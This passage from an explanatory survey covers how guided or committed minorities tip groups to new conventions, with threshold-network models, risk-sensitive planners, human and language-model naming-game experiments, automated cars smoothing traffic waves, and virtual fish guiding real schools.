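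Agents may also differ in how readily they follow. Suppose 100 agents all respond to one another. Half switch once 20 percent of the others have, and the other half only at 60 percent. If the guide fixes 20 of the reluctant agents, the 50 willing ones follow, which brings the total to 70, and the remaining 30 then switch too. If the guide fixes 20 willing agents, the other 30 willing ones follow, but the total stops at 50. Como and colleagues prove that in a fully connected group, fixing the most reluctant agents is always the best choice, because the willing ones would have followed anyway.

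In other networks, a natural shortcut is to pick the agents with the most connections. Como and colleagues tested this on random networks of up to 70 agents. They first used their own search algorithm to find a small set that converts everyone. It starts with every agent at 1 and repeats three steps:

1. It picks an agent at random and checks whether that agent would be willing to choose 1, given what the others are doing now.
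2. If the agent is willing and currently at 1, the algorithm sets it to 0, because the others are enough to bring it back.
3. If the agent is willing and currently at 0, the algorithm sets it to 1 with a small probability, which lets the search escape from dead ends.

The agents left at 1 always form a large enough set, and over a long run the algorithm spends most of its time on the smallest such sets. In small networks, where the researchers could check every possibility, it performed well compared with the true optimum. When they instead fixed the same number of best-connected agents, only about 30 percent of the larger networks ended up at 1.

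Choosing agents one at a time, always adding the one that converts the most others, doesn't solve the problem either. In the fully connected warehouse, guiding the first three companies converts nobody, adding a fourth only makes the others indifferent, and adding a fifth converts six. A guide who judged each addition by its immediate effect would see no reason to continue after the first. An agent's influence on its neighbours is also different from its ability at the task. In the test of PSI with one fast agent, the fast agent wasn't the best one to guide.

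The model assumes that guided agents never waver and that the others respond without error. It also has only two actions, so it provides little evidence about a game like Hanabi.

### Changing how some agents treat risk

A guide can also change how some agents make decisions without dictating their actions. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, calculate how many agents a planner must make more willing to take risks. In their example, agents meet random partners and choose A or B. The table shows an agent's own payoff.

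| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses B** | 3 | 2 |

Everyone does best if all choose A, but B is safer against an unknown partner. An agent that cares only about its average payoff prefers A when more than two thirds of the group choose it.

The model gives each agent a risk parameter β. The agent values an uncertain payoff *Z* at

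(1/β) ln E[e^(βZ)],

or at its ordinary average if β is zero. A positive β gives extra weight to the highest payoffs. Suppose 10 percent of the group choose A. On average, A is then worth 0.4 and B is worth 2.1. With β = 2, the agent values A at 2.85 and B at 2.25, so it chooses A. In fact, it prefers A as soon as slightly more than 2 percent of the group choose it.

At each step, one random agent reconsiders its choice. It usually takes the action it prefers, but occasionally makes a mistake. Mohammadi and colleagues study which outcomes the group spends almost all its time in as mistakes become very rare. These depend on how many mistakes it takes to move the group from one outcome to another.

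With 100 ordinary agents, the group leaves B only after 67 have chosen A by mistake, while 34 mistakes are enough to leave A. The group therefore spends nearly all its time at B. If the planner gives 34 agents a β of 2, all 34 prefer A after three mistakes. If 33 ordinary agents then choose A by mistake, the total reaches 67 and the rest follow. Going back still takes 34 mistakes, so A becomes the long-run outcome. With only 33 modified agents, 34 ordinary agents would have to choose A by mistake, the same number needed to go back.

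If ordinary agents choose A only after a share τ of the group has chosen it, the share of modified agents must exceed 2τ − 1.

| Ordinary agents' threshold τ | Share the planner must modify in a large group |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | None |
| Exactly 1/2 | One agent is enough, so the share shrinks towards zero |
| Above 1/2 | More than 2τ − 1, however large the group |

Making the modified agents even bolder by raising β can't compensate for having too few of them. Once they all choose A, a higher β doesn't change their choices, and the ordinary agents respond only to how many others choose A. If β is so low that the modified agents still wait for half the group or more to choose A, the planner can't secure A even by modifying almost everyone.

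The original warehouse game has a threshold of 40 percent, so a group that makes rare mistakes ends up on Space even without guidance. The harder version has a threshold of 87.5 percent, so the planner would have to modify more than 75 percent of a large group.

These results describe the very long run. Mohammadi and colleagues don't calculate how long the change takes, and it could be an extremely long time. If ordinary agents err 1 percent of the time, the chance that 33 of the 66 err at the same moment is less than 1 in 10⁴⁷. A planner who can't wait for that to happen needs 67 agents to choose A, about twice as many as the formula gives.

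Modifying too few agents can also do harm. With β = 2, modifying between about 4 and 33 percent of the agents leaves the group split, with the modified agents choosing A and everyone else choosing B. At 30 percent, the modified agents earn 1.2 on average and the others earn 2.3. The group average is 1.97, slightly below the 2 that everyone earned before. Only the modified agents lose, since the others benefit from meeting them.

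The number required also depends on whether the planner changes existing members or adds new ones. In the group of 100, modifying 34 agents is enough, but a planner who leaves the original members alone must add 51 risk-takers. More are needed because each addition enlarges the group that has to tip, and all the original members remain cautious.

### Committed minorities among people and language models

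In experiments with people, a minority can overturn a convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, had people coordinate on an arbitrary convention and then brought in confederates who pushed for a different one. The confederates worked for the researchers and never gave in, which makes them similar to agents with a fixed policy.

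Centola and colleagues paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. Anyone in a group could meet anyone else, and the researchers varied the share of confederates, who tried to change the norm. The confederates consistently succeeded once their share passed a threshold, below which the old norm held. That threshold was roughly a quarter of the group, according to Psych Safety's summary of the study, *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*.

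A quarter is well below the half that the majority game requires in a fully connected group. One likely reason is that people in such experiments meet one partner at a time and judge the group from a few recent encounters, so some of them meet the minority, by chance, more often than its size would suggest.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a share *c* of a large group is committed to the new convention, and everyone else uses whatever most of their last few partners used. If *x* is the total share using the new convention, and f(x) is the chance that most of a person's remembered partners used it, the group settles where

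x = c + (1 − c)f(x).

If each member remembers three partners and a quarter of the group is committed, 16 percent of the others will have met at least two committed members. They switch to the committed members' choice, which raises its share of the group from 25 to 37 percent. The share rises to 48 and then 60 percent in the next rounds, and keeps rising until everyone has switched. If only a tenth of the group is committed, the share stalls at about 17 percent.

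| Partners each person remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 11 | 24% |
| Everyone | 50% |

The model leaves out much of what people do, such as guessing that a norm is about to change. But it suggests that the threshold depends on how members form their picture of the group, as well as on the payoffs. A learning agent that averages over thousands of episodes has a long memory, so guiding a quarter of the group may not be enough.

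*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) extends this research to groups of language models. The models play the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to produce the same word, using their memory of past rounds to guess what the next partner will choose. They adapt through that memory, without further training. As in the experiment with people, a committed minority of models could replace a convention that the others had settled on.

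No single threshold seems to apply across groups. The same paper cites theoretical models that predict a critical mass of 10 to 40 percent. It also cites studies that propose 30 to 40 percent for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and others in which minorities as small as 0.3 percent set off large linguistic or social changes. The lowest figure is the hardest to interpret because, outside the laboratory, a small minority may have an unusually large audience, or the old convention may already have been losing support. Either would make the minority more effective than its size suggests.

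### Automated cars in traffic

Traffic is a clear case where guiding one member was enough. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards. If each driver's drop in speed is 10 percent larger than that of the car in front, a drop of 1 km/h becomes 6.7 km/h after 20 cars. Eventually, cars have to stop for no visible reason.

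In *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Stern and colleagues (2018) had more than 20 cars drive around a single-lane ring until stop-and-go waves appeared. They then switched one car, less than 5 percent of the traffic, to automated speed control. It held a steadier speed, letting the gap in front of it grow and shrink as the car ahead sped up and slowed down. The waves died down, hard braking almost disappeared, and the group's fuel use fell by up to about 40 percent.

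This car succeeded despite being a far smaller share of the group than is needed to change a convention, because its influence was physical. The driver behind it couldn't overtake and had to match its speed to avoid a collision. That gave the next driver a smoother-moving car to follow. The drivers also had no rival convention to give up. They kept following the car in front as before, so nobody had to learn anything or be worse off until the others joined in.

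On an open highway, cars are less tightly coupled and their positions are less fixed, because other drivers can change lanes, overtake a controlled car, or move into the gap it leaves. In November 2022, researchers tested 100 controlled cars in rush-hour traffic near Nashville, using controllers trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing*, estimate energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars, though savings across the whole highway may not have been as large. They describe the estimate as a trend because precise measurements were difficult to obtain from the roadside video.

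Neither test involved equilibrium selection, because smoother driving helps nearly everyone whatever the others do. Choosing a side of the road does involve it, since keeping left helps only if the others keep left too. An automated car that tried to change which side people use would face the same threshold as the guided warehouse companies, and the consequences of failing to reach it would be much worse.

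### Virtual fish guiding a real school

Animals in a group also respond to one another's movements, but they can ignore a guide. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Closed-loop Guidance of Fish Schools*, Shibayama and Kawashima (2026) tried to lead schools of rummy-nose tetras from one end of a tank to the other. A camera tracked the real fish, and a screen behind the tank showed virtual fish that moved in response.

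The researchers trained the virtual guide fish in simulation, with a reward that gave 30 percent of the weight to staying near the school and 70 percent to moving towards the target end. The simulated school ignored the guide 60 percent of the time, so the guide couldn't rely on a response. The guide did no further learning in the tank. It swam towards the target while the school was close and turned back when it got too far ahead. A guide that swam to the target and stayed there would have lost contact with the school.

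Each trial lasted about 18 minutes, and the target end changed every 108 seconds. The researchers scored guidance from −1 to 1, where 1 means the centre of the school was always at the target end and 0 means it was in the middle on average. They compared one fixed formation of four virtual fish with two or three that moved independently, each following its own part of the school.

| Guides | Virtual fish on screen | Score with five real fish | Score with eight real fish |
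|---|---|---|---|
| One formation | 4 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Two independent guides | 2 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Three independent guides | 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Guidance worked in every case, but the effect was modest. A score of 0.12 means the school's average position was 56 percent of the way to the target end, compared with 50 percent without influence. With eight fish, the best score corresponds to about 54 percent.

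The decline from five fish to eight was statistically significant for every kind of guide. The virtual fish behaved much the same in both cases, so the decline probably came from how the real fish responded. Shibayama and Kawashima suggest that fish in a larger school pay more attention to one another and less to the screen, though they didn't measure this. Their explanation would fit the warehouse example, in which each additional unguided peer dilutes the influence of the guided ones. However, each condition had only four trials, and the fish all came from the same group of twelve, so the trials weren't fully independent.

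The guides also had to be easy to notice, because their share of the group matters little if the others can't see them clearly. In an earlier test with three real fish, the formation scored 0.17 against a white background but 0.02 against a black one. Virtual fish at 60 percent of real size also scored 0.02.

Adding independent guides didn't help. Neither two nor three of them did significantly better than the single formation, which scored highest in both group sizes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the formation had more virtual fish on the screen. But in groups of eight fish, three independent guides did no better than two, and in groups of five the difference was small.

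The independent guides also failed to act together. Each headed for the target about as often as the formation did, but at different times. Shibayama and Kawashima measured how closely the guides' movements matched, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.12 with five real fish and 0.05 with eight. The researchers had trained a single guide and copied it, so the guides received no information about each other. In the warehouse, five guided companies sway the group because all five choose Space at the same time. Guides that only occasionally pull in the same direction don't have this combined effect, and the researchers propose training them as a cooperative team.
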